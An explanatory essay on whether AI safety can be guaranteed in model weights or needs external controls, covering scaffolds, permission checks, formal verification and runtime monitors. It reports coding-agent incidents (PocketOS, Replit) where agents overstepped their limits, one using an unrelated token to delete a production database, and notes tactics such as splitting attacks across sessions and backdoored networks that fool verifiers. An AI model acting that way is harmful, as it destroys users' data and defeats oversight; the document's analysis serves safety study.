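# Can Safety Be Guaranteed in a Model's Weights, or Does It Need External Control?

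## How a trained model is built, deployed and safeguarded

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it can do many different tasks, such as answering questions, writing code and operating other software. Developers try to make these models safe by training them to avoid harmful behaviour and by surrounding them with software and people that limit what they can do. AI safety researchers disagree about how much training can achieve, and in particular about whether anyone could establish before release that a model is safe and then rely on it without further safeguards.

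### Weights and training

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical units that pass values on to the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight. Engineers design the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, but training sets the weights. During training, the program makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. When training stops, the weights and the architecture together determine how the model responds to an input, apart from some randomness where the software picks among likely outputs. If the model refuses a request, the refusal is the combined effect of a great many weights rather than the result of a line of code.

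The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of text. This produces a base model that is good at continuing almost any kind of text, including harmful text.

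Post-training then turns the base model into something usable, and most safety training happens at this stage. In supervised fine-tuning the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The amounts of data can be small next to pretraining: Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, cite about 13,000 demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and 161,000 preference comparisons in a well-known public dataset. (Both are old by now, and Bengio and colleagues note how little the public knows about the way developers build and safeguard the most advanced models.)

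Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on radiology images. Whatever its purpose, fine-tuning alters the same weights that safety training set. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot control who fine-tunes it or recall it afterwards.

Using the finished model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so new information can enter only through the input, such as the user's question, a document, or the earlier part of the conversation. Many recent models generate intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

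### From text to action

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it book a flight or edit a file, developers add a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompts, memory and tools and carries out its actions. A scaffold is also commonly called a "harness", though Ng and colleagues use that word to include permission systems and human oversight. The deployed system consists of the model and its scaffold, permissions, monitors, users and surroundings. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

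Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. The scaffold sends the model a text that lists the available tools and the format for calling them. The model proposes each action by producing output in that format, such as the name of a tool and some arguments. Ordinary code in the scaffold then reads the output, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

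The loop also adds capability. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a base model with modest abilities can become a powerful agent once it has tools and persistent memory, and that the capability then lies in the scaffold as much as in the model. If so, a safety test of the bare model covers only part of what people use.

### One request, and where a safeguard can sit

Suppose an employee types "delete the old customer records" to an agent with access to the company's database. The scaffold combines that request with the company's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model first outputs a query about the structure of the customer table. The scaffold runs it, and the result shows two relevant columns, last purchase and last login. The request doesn't specify which column determines whether a record is old, or what the cutoff is. The model then outputs a command to delete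 the records of all customers with no purchase in two years. The scaffold sends the command to the database along with a stored credential, the database deletes the rows, and the model writes that the task is complete.

A safeguard could have stepped in at six places along the way:

- In the weights. Training can make it more likely that the model stops and asks what "old" means. Anthropic constructs ambiguous scenarios in training and reinforces the choice to pause. The company found that its model Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. That is a tendency in the right direction; how often Claude goes ahead when it should have asked is a different number.
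- In the prompt. The company's standing instructions can include "never delete data without confirmation". The model receives this as more text, so its force depends on how the trained model responds to instructions.
- In a classifier on inputs or outputs. A separate program, often a trained model itself, reads what goes in or comes out and blocks what it recognises as harmful. A filter for dangerous content would probably let this request through, since the sentence is perfectly innocent.
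- In a permission check. Code between the model's output and the tool can refuse all deletions, or the credential can be one that only allows reading.
- In a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to anything valuable. The agent works on a copy of the database, and a mistaken deletion costs the company a copy.
- With a human, who approves the command before it runs or reverses it later. Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts, and its coding product now offers a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan once.

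Training and prompt instructions both act through the model's own output. The other four are external controls, meaning that something outside the model's weights enforces limits on its actions or their effects. In Ansari's analysis, fine-tuning removes the controls inside the model, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist. External controls are now ordinary commercial products, and the three providers that Ansari examined most closely (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) all offer output filtering, action permissions and sandboxing. His ratings show that the technology is in production, not how well it withstands an adversary, and he finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that is itself running the model.

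Something close to the deletion example happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Most of what is known comes from its founder, Jer Crane. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a staging environment, where changes are tested away from live data. It found an access token unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider, Railway, in nine seconds. The volume held the production database and its latest backups. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Crane later said that Railway had recovered the recent data.

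Several of the six places show up in this story. The model had been through safety training, and PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration. Neither prevented the deletion. But the external controls were missing or weak as well. The token had a limited purpose and broad permissions, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the staging environment did not confine the agent, and Railway's interface required no confirmation. The case is therefore good evidence that instructions in a prompt are not enforceable limits, and poor evidence about how a well-built set of external controls would have performed. (The agent also produced a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. A text that a model generates on request afterwards does little to establish what caused the action.)

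In a similar earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), which drew on the user's posts. A freeze on changes was in force, but whatever it consisted of, it did not block the command.

### The argument from opacity, adaptivity and distribution shift

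Incidents like these show that trained safety behaviour sometimes fails. A more ambitious argument holds that it could never have supported a guarantee in the first place. Put into steps, it goes like this:

1. A static guarantee is a claim that someone establishes before deployment and that is meant to hold afterwards without further checking, within stated conditions. For the database agent it might be "no customer record less than seven years old is ever deleted", which is a safety property, a statement that some specified bad event never happens.
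2. A static guarantee needs a system that people can check, that stays as it was when they checked it, and that meets the conditions they checked it for.
3. Trained models are opaque. Neither people nor feasible programs can tell from the weights how a model will behave, so the system cannot be checked in the way the guarantee requires.
4. Deployed models are adaptive. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and new memory, context or tools change the behaviour even when the weights stay put, so the system does not remain as it was.
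5. Models in use meet distribution shift, a difference between the inputs and situations of training or testing and those of deployment. So the conditions are not the ones anybody checked.
6. Therefore the weights cannot carry a static guarantee of safety.
7. Therefore safety has to come from external control and from runtime monitors, components that observe a system in operation and raise an alarm or intervene.

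*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) deals with autonomous systems such as robots. A barrier certificate is a mathematical function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the paper studies certificates that a program has learned from data. It proposes runtime monitoring instead of complete verification because data coverage is incomplete, distributions shift, and black-box models are hard to verify formally. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to validate AI agents, describes a gap that static testing cannot close once systems adapt in the field.

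The premises in steps 3 to 5 can each be partly true. For example, a model might be opaque in general and still allow a proof about one narrow behaviour, and a developer can freeze the weights or restrict the inputs. If any one of the three premises held without exception, step 6 would follow. If all three hold only partly, the conclusion depends on how large the exceptions are and what the guarantee is meant to cover.

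Step 7 does not follow from step 6, because showing that the weights cannot provide a guarantee does not show that anything else can. Step 7 needs the further premise that monitors and controls do better on the same three tests, which is not obvious. A classifier that is a neural network is also opaque. Permission rules written for last year's tools may not fit this year's, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) notes that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do, which become outdated as models improve. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats runtime monitoring as essential for robots, but lists incomplete coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and too many alerts as ways monitors fail.

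A monitor also usually has no ground truth at run time, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation. It can detect that the agent deleted 40,000 customer records, but it cannot look up whether those were the ones the employee meant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that some properties engineers have verified in advance cannot be monitored directly in operation. A blunt rule such as "this credential cannot delete anything" does much better on all three tests, but it also stops the employee from getting the old records deleted.

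There are three broad views on where a model's safety should come from. The first is that it should come from the weights, because a model trained well enough will behave safely wherever it runs. Ng and colleagues, who oppose this view, call it the dominant paradigm. They estimate from the titles of 28,560 papers at three leading machine-learning conferences that there is eight to twelve times as much work on training-time alignment as on deployment-time safeguards. They hold the second view, that safety should come from the deployed system, and propose a "runtime contract" that blocks dangerous actions and requires checkable evidence that a task was done. The third view is that neither approach is enough alone. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but their finding that layering multiple safeguards can make AI systems more robust supports this view. Anthropic combines both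 approaches. It trains its models to recognise malicious instructions hidden in documents, monitors live traffic for the same attacks, and warns customers that even together these safeguards "are not a guarantee".

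## When safety belongs to the weights and when to the deployment

Part of the disagreement between these views comes from different meanings of "safe". People who look for safety in the weights are usually referring to what a model will write or refuse to write. People who look for it in the deployed system usually mean that nobody comes to harm when the system is in use. The weights can determine what a model will write, but whether anyone comes to harm also depends on facts outside the weights.

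### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have exact definitions for claims about what a program does as it runs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) builds on Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction between safety properties and liveness properties. The rule that the database agent never deletes a recent customer record is a safety property. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler) summarises a liveness property as an assertion that something good eventually happens, such as the agent answering every request.

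Alpern and Schneider treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, each of which results from a single action in the state before. (If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.) A property is a set of runs, namely the acceptable ones, and a program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

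if σ ∉ P, then there is some i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

Every violation of a safety property shows up within a finite stretch of the run, and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. A runtime monitor can therefore, in principle, catch the violation when it occurs. With a liveness property, any finite stretch can still continue into an acceptable run, so nobody can identify a moment when the property failed.

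Whether a requirement is a safety property or a liveness property depends on its exact wording. Suppose the company doesn't mind deletions as long as somebody restores the records. "Every deleted record eventually comes back" is a liveness property, because a missing record may still be restored later. "Every deleted record comes back within 24 hours" is a safety property, because it has been violated once a record stays missing past the deadline. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Most people want some of both from an assistant, since an agent that refuses every request never deletes the wrong record but is useless.

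The definition doesn't mention harm. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is a queue that serves requests in the order they arrive, where the "bad thing" is serving someone out of turn. Whoever writes the property chooses the bad event, and until someone has chosen one, calling a model safe has no definite meaning. An engineer can pass or fail a ladder by testing it against a stated load. A team that probes a language model for known problems may find plenty of them, but it has no standard for passing the model unless someone has stated what the model must not do, and in which uses. A ladder holds the same weight whether or not it has a rating. The rating only changes what a buyer is entitled to conclude, and a bad rating can mislead the buyer.

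Many quantitative claims in AI safety are also not safety properties in this sense. For example, "the model gives a harmful answer in fewer than one in a million conversations" is a claim about a rate, so no single run can violate it.

### The function and the run

The weights and the architecture define a function from an input text to a probability for each possible next piece of text. Some properties concern this function alone. "Never outputs the string s", where s might be a password, is an example. To find out whether it is true, one needs the weights, the architecture and the rule by which the software picks from the probabilities, but one doesn't need to know who is using the model or why. (The rule does matter. A standard language model gives every piece of text at least a tiny probability, so under unrestricted random sampling "never" is strictly false, and the claim has to be about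 the most likely output or about a very small chance.)

"No patient comes to harm" is a property of the model running in its environment. It depends on who reads the output, whether they check it and what equipment acts on it. Similarly, given the same input, the database agent's weights produce the same deletion command whether the stored credential permits deletion or only reading. The rows disappear if the credential permits deletion; otherwise the database returns an error. Even a perfect understanding of the weights would not reveal which will happen.

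Assumptions about the environment connect properties of output strings to properties of runs. Suppose the model never outputs a deletion command, and the scaffold can delete records only when the model outputs one. Then the agent never deletes a record. This conclusion about runs depends on both the weights and the scaffold. Without the assumption about the scaffold, a property of strings may provide very little safety. A model that never outputs a string s might still output it backwards, or output half of it in each of two calls, and a short script can then reconstruct s.

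A useful claim about harm has to name the range of environments it covers. A guarantee that no harm occurs in any environment would be a fact about the weights, since it would hold wherever they were deployed, but no weights could meet it. For almost any harm, some environment produces it regardless of the model, such as a scaffold that deletes records before it calls the model.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse

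In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that safety efforts were focused on the wrong thing. Their essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, starts from the premise that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it. For example, an email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks her to open a link could be ordinary or a phishing attempt, depending on the page behind the link.

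An attacker who asks a model for a phishing email decides what the model sees and has no reason to show it the phishing page. The request can therefore be word for word the same as a request for a real reminder. The model is a function of its input, so it can't treat identical requests differently. Neither better training nor a more intelligent model would help, because the input doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two cases.

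A developer could still train the model to refuse both requests, but then it would refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that too great a loss. They conclude that defences against misuse must primarily sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which have had a couple of decades to improve.

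They apply the same reasoning to disinformation and to biological weapons. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context separately. This may even work better than lying, since they cite research in which true but misleading information on social media did about 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false information. In the biological case, most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that certainly couldn't help would have to refuse all bioengineering. (The essay adds that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard part was the laboratory work. That was a judgement about the models and the internet of early 2024, and it doesn't automatically carry over to stronger models.)

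The premise about information holds up well for a chatbot that writes one email, but it is weaker for agents. The essay advises testers to watch for systems that could automate a whole attack, from scanning social media profiles through writing the email to taking over the account and hiding the traces. A model that does all of this also has the malicious steps in its input. An attacker can split the work across separate sessions, or claim that it is an authorised security test, and the model then again lacks the information it needs. But splitting the work takes effort and skill, so training can make an attack harder even where it can't prevent one.

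How much is lost by refusing a whole category of requests varies from case to case. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as an exception to their rule. A reader pointed out that it fits the rule, because consent is not visible in the request, so a model can refuse non-consensual images only by refusing all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and corrected the essay, adding that many developers do refuse all such images and that doing so is worthwhile. So the model can be the right place for a safeguard even when it lacks the context, provided that a blanket refusal blocks little of value.

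Narayanan and Kapoor make two exceptions in the essay. One is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and the other is the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text. They limit their main claim to misuse, which includes cheating on homework as well as crime. They think the argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as accidents and bias, and they say it makes sense to study the model when people rely on wrong legal or medical advice. The deletion of PocketOS's database was an accident, and no attacker was hiding anything from the agent, so this argument applies to it only indirectly.

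Their preferred alternative for closed models is to look for misuse after the fact. An analyst can learn much more from the hundreds of queries an account may have sent than a model can from one, and a real disinformation campaign is evidence of intent. They concede that developers have published too little for anyone to know how well this works. This approach also can't be used when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

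Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, that other safety interventions belong at the level of the system or the deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is sensible, but where to intervene is a slightly different question from what safety is a property of, which is the subject of the title he objects to. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they did not consider aligning models useless. The remaining dispute is about how much to intervene at each level, and it has to be settled separately for each kind of harm.

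### Safety as a property of whole systems

Engineers who study accidents reached a similar position long before language models. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, distinguishes safety from reliability. An engineer can determine the reliability of a single valve, which is how likely it is to meet its specification under given conditions. But it is meaningless to ask whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in and what the other parts do. A gun that fires every time is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but it is much less safe in the mall. Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and doesn't exist in any single part.

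Her approach treats safety as a problem of control. Designers state the constraints the whole system must obey and then ask what enforces each one. For the Mars Polar Lander, one constraint was that the descent engines stay on until the spacecraft reaches the surface. The software mistook sensor noise for a landing and shut the engines down. That kind of fault is hard to find by examining the sensor or the software alone.

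The same reasoning applies to safeguards, which are also parts of the system. The chemical plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, had many of them. But according to *Engineering a Safer World*, the plant had turned off the refrigeration unit to save money, and management had raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 to 20 °C to match. The scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas could only handle much lower pressures, and the water curtain reached only 40 to 50 feet, while the gas escaped at 108 feet. An output filter or a permission check on an AI agent can likewise look fine on its own and do nothing in the system as deployed.

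Safety is emergent, so it has to be judged across the whole system, but the best repair may still be to a single part. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, writes that engineers still have to understand individual components, and that a safe design controls both their behaviour and their interactions. Her first priority is to eliminate a hazard, her second is to make it rarer, and her last resort is to limit the damage. This order favours some changes to components. In hospitals, for example, staff sometimes connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine. Warnings and procedures reduce these errors, but redesigning one component, the connector, so that the two physically don't fit together eliminates them.

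Philosophers have a related dispute over whether all dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, are intrinsic. A disposition is intrinsic if a perfect duplicate of the object would have to share it, and extrinsic if a duplicate might lack it. The fragility of a glass vase, the standard example of a disposition, looks intrinsic because it depends on the structure of the glass. A town's vulnerability looks extrinsic, because an identical town with an army nearby would be less vulnerable. The philosopher Park reports that David Lewis, Mark Johnston and George Molnar take all dispositions to be intrinsic, while Jennifer McKitrick defends extrinsic ones with six examples, which Park disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the question as open.

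The duplicate test is unusually concrete for model weights, because anyone who has the file can make a perfect copy. The copy has the same tendency to answer a certain question with a certain text. "This model endangers patients" can be true of a copy that controls a drug pump and false of a copy on a disconnected laptop, so the danger looks extrinsic. But we can redescribe it as "This model would endanger patients if someone connected it to a drug pump", which is true of both copies. Lewis makes a similar observation in *Finkish Dispositions* about a disc that looks yellow to him. We can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair has the disposition, and in simple cases it doesn't matter which.

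So we don't need to settle whether danger is a property of the weights or of the deployment. People on either side can agree on every fact, as long as those who attribute danger to the weights specify that the weights are dangerous when deployed with the drug pump. Problems arise when people leave that condition out. Lewis also notes a harder kind of case, which he calls finkish, in which bringing the two things together would change their dispositions. A model that stores memories about its users comes close to this.

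### One set of weights in several scaffolds

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the dependence on context as B = f(M, S, C). B is the deployed system's behaviour, M is the weights, S is the scaffolding (prompts, memory, document retrieval, interface and tools), and C is the context, including the users, task and oversight. A test of M alone cannot determine B unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

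Their example is a pair of clinical deployments with identical weights. In one, the scaffold passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first response. In the other, the scaffold requires the model to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The example is hypothetical, but one possible pair with the same M and a different B is enough to show that M doesn't determine B. It doesn't show how much B varies in practice.

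Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Two outside coders read each benchmark's documentation and scored it from 0 to 2 on eight aspects of how a system works with its users. None measured verification support, meaning whether the output helps a user check it. Only τ-bench, a test of tool-using agents, scored above 0 for measuring whether users can steer how the model reaches its answer, and it scored 1. The coders agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.87). However, the eight aspects come mostly from research on human-computer interaction, as Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge, and few of the benchmarks are mainly about safety. The audit establishes that there is a gap in what benchmarks measure, but not that the gap has hurt anyone.

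The paper then reports an experiment in which three models each received 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's question. This produced 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain, one told the model to clarify the request first, one told it to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, and one told it to state its uncertainty and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two raters scored the transcripts without knowing which prompt had produced them. The table gives the average score for verification support, from 0 to 2, on the 12 questions that left out something important.

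| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Switching Claude Opus 4.7 from the plain prompt to the checking prompt, with its weights fixed, raised its score from near the bottom of the scale to the top in all 12 transcripts. That supports the claim that the weights alone don't determine behaviour. But the same prompt had no measurable effect on GPT-4o, and Llama 4 Scout scored lower with it than with the plain prompt, although its differences were not statistically significant. The paper calls GPT-4o "saturated", but that word doesn't fit a score of 0.33 out of 2. If a scaffold's effect depends this much on the model, the weights matter too. Somebody who tested the checking prompt on Claude and then switched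 to GPT-4o would lose the entire benefit without changing the scaffold.

The four scaffolds in this experiment were only texts, which can have an effect only through the model that reads them, so some dependence on the weights was to be expected. A credential without delete permission would have blocked deletions by all three models equally, but the experiment included no control of that type. It was also small, with 12 transcripts behind each number in the table, and one of the three models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test and leave a larger study with real users for later. Nobody measured whether the better-supported answers would have led people to make better decisions.

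### Three hard cases

The exceptions in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay are cases where the output is itself the bad event. If a system generates an image of child sexual abuse, the violation is complete, regardless of who asked for it or what they do next. Never generating such an image is therefore a property of the function the model computes, and also of every run of a system that gets its images only from that model. This is about as close as a harm comes to depending on the weights alone. Memorised copyrighted text fits less neatly than the essay suggests, because whether reproducing it is a violation depends on who owns the rights, which the text alone doesn't determine. A publisher, for example, may reproduce a novel to which it owns the rights.

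When the bad event is not in the output, developers can replace the property they care about with a stricter one that the weights could satisfy. For example, a model that never generates intimate images of anyone never generates non-consensual ones. The stricter rule also forbids legitimate uses, and losing them is tolerable for nude images but absurd for emails. Training may not achieve the stricter property, either. If even one strange input makes the model produce a forbidden image, the weights lack the property, however rarely anyone finds that input.

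Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data to try to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, rather than one that has it and refuses to share it. If this works, users can't persuade the model to reveal that knowledge, and every copy of the weights lacks it. But if the deployed system includes a web search, the missing information can arrive in the input, and a capable model may be able to explain it and fill in the gaps. So keeping a recipe out of the weights doesn't guarantee that users can't get it from the system, because that also depends on the system's tools.

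The last case is a model whose refusal depends on something like a belief about its user. Suppose a hospital's assistant tells nurses the maximum dose of a sedative but refuses to tell patients. Training can make the model answer when the input indicates a nurse and refuse otherwise, but it can't ensure that the indication is true. In a public chat window, anybody can type "I am a nurse", and the model has no way to check. The hospital can fix this without changing the weights by having staff log in and letting the scaffold insert the verified role in a field that users can't edit. If the model follows that field and ignores what users type about themselves, it won't tell the dose to patients without a nurse's login. The login is useless if users can persuade the model to disregard the field, and whether they can depends on the weights.

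## What a static guarantee is and how far proofs about networks reach

Before releasing the hospital's assistant, a developer can aim for one of three strengths of guarantee that it will obey the verified role field, whatever a user types.

- A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set. For example: for every message of up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), if the role field reads "patient", the output contains no dose. A single exception makes it false.
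- A probabilistic guarantee is a proof that failures are rare. It names a distribution of inputs and a limit, such as one failure per million messages drawn from that distribution.
- A statistical guarantee also limits how often failures occur, but the evidence is a sample of trials. It therefore comes with a confidence level, because the sample might have been lucky.

Only a worst-case guarantee can establish a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. The other two limit the failure rate without identifying which inputs cause the failures.

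### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 independent trials and the model never reveals a dose to a patient. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0003. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

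A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 amounts to 3,000 failures over 10 million uses. The real number could be zero, but the developer can't tell from the tests. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need 30 million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that actual use resembles them. If the 10,000 trials are 100 rewordings of each of 100 scenarios, and the model treats rewordings alike, then the effective sample is closer to 100 and the bound is closer to 3%. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because a patient who wants the dose will try one phrasing after another, rather than pick messages at random from the developer's test set, and may post the one that works. The tests measured how often the model fails on a typical message, so they are little help in estimating how long a determined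 user needs to find a failure.

### Proving a bound on a small network

Testing can't provide a worst-case guarantee, because nobody can test infinitely many inputs. In formal verification, a program takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then looks for either a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set or a counterexample.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

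y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation calculates a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. Since both inputs lie in [0, 1], x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLU, each neuron lies in [0, 1], so their sum lies in [0, 2], which does not prove the specification. The bound is correct but loose, because the method allows both neurons to reach 1 together, although one is always 0 when the other is positive.

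Splitting the problem into cases recovers the lost information. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is 1, so the specification holds.

Verification researchers call a method sound if everything it claims to prove is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Splitting makes the method complete, at a price. Every neuron may be on or off, so each extra neuron can double the number of cases, and n neurons can require 2ⁿ of them. (In the toy network the two neurons depend on the same difference, which is why two cases were enough instead of four.)

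*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in any network would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. The paper's program, also called Reluplex, starts with values that may break the ReLU rule at some neurons and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into cases only when the repairs don't produce an answer, so many neurons never need a split.

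The Reluplex paper tested its verification method on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so checking every on/off combination of these units separately could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. These proofs are worst-case guarantees about the weights. Earlier tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

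### How large the networks are now

Verification teams have compared their programs in a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which ended in July 2026. The best program, α,β-CROWN, combines refined versions of the two methods above, bounds and splitting, and runs them on graphics chips. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

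The table shows some of the networks behind those problems.

| Network | Parameters | What the programs try to prove | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class across a region around a sentence's reworded versions | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories obey rules across ranges of five inputs | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 | 200 |
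| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label if selected pixels change slightly | 18 |

The largest network here has 138 million parameters, or weights, while large open-weight language models have hundreds of billions or more. Parameter count also understates the gap, because language models are transformers, whose internal operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The image transformers in the competition had to be shallow and narrow, and they label only about 60% of images correctly on a standard ten-class test. The 94% also describes problems chosen for a competition with time limits, and nearly a third of them come from the tiny sentence classifiers.

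Those classifiers are the closest the competition comes to a chatbot. One detects when a user is asking whether the chatbot is a robot, and the other screens medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for that sentence and its machine-generated rewordings. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and nobody has proved anything about the language model that produces the numbers. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, which would make the proof part of an external control.

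*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a real but old language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. The method certified 40% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002, but swapping one word for another should change those numbers by far more. The bounds also include a safety multiplier of 2, which the researchers chose because 1.5 let some false certificates through. A check against samples supports that choice, but it is weaker than a proof.

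### Errors in the verifier and in the arithmetic

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. The winner did so once, and an early prototype did so 955 times. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote over two months under its developers' direction, had no recorded errors. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof can go unnoticed if no rival verifier finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some problems whose answers they know in advance. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for every verifier to output a proof that others can check.

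A proof can also be correct but not apply to the deployed network. Most verifiers model a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. This rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Computed from left to right in the common 64-bit format, this gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs more digits than the format can hold and is rounded down to 2⁵³. Computed as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gives 1. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in an order that varies from run to run.

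Szász and his co-authors turned this into an attack. They built networks with a hidden component that detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and changes the network's behaviour in a chosen environment. Such a network is harmless when computed with exact numbers, so a verifier approves it, but it can behave differently once deployed. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. The experiment shows that a guarantee about the weights also depends on the hardware and software that run them. It doesn't show that ordinary networks often violate their guarantees this way, because the component was planted on purpose.

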